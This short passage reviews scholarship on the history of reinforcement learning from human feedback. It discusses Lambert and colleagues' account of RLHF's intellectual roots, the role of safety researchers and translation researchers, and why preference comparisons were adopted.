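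Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe RLHF as a combination of ideas from several fields. They trace the idea of weighing outcomes from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 through Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism to Frank Ramsey's work on probability, and trace the optimisation methods to control theory. They worry that RLHF inherits assumptions from each field. Minimising a machine's energy use, for example, has a definite best answer, while people's preferences change over time and differ from person to person. They also note that papers on RLHF seldom discuss the closely related topic of inverse reinforcement learning. The 2017 paper did discuss it, so the connection seems to have weakened later.

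For language models, Lambert and colleagues give safety researchers a larger role. They write that this branch began with work on how value alignment might scale with learned reward models, and cite the 2018 paper by Leike, Krueger and colleagues. Their account reasonably describes the route through OpenAI, although Christiano's prototype came more than a year before that paper. It leaves out the translation researchers, who had fitted reward models to human judgements of text and trained against them six months before the 2018 paper.

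In *Lecture 8* of the course accompanying his later textbook, the RLHF Book, Lambert says that preferences became central to the method because the alignment community wanted to optimise for complicated objectives such as "human values". His account fits the contrast with translation and summarisation researchers, who mostly used ratings. It fits the 2017 experiments less well, because Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons for practical reasons.
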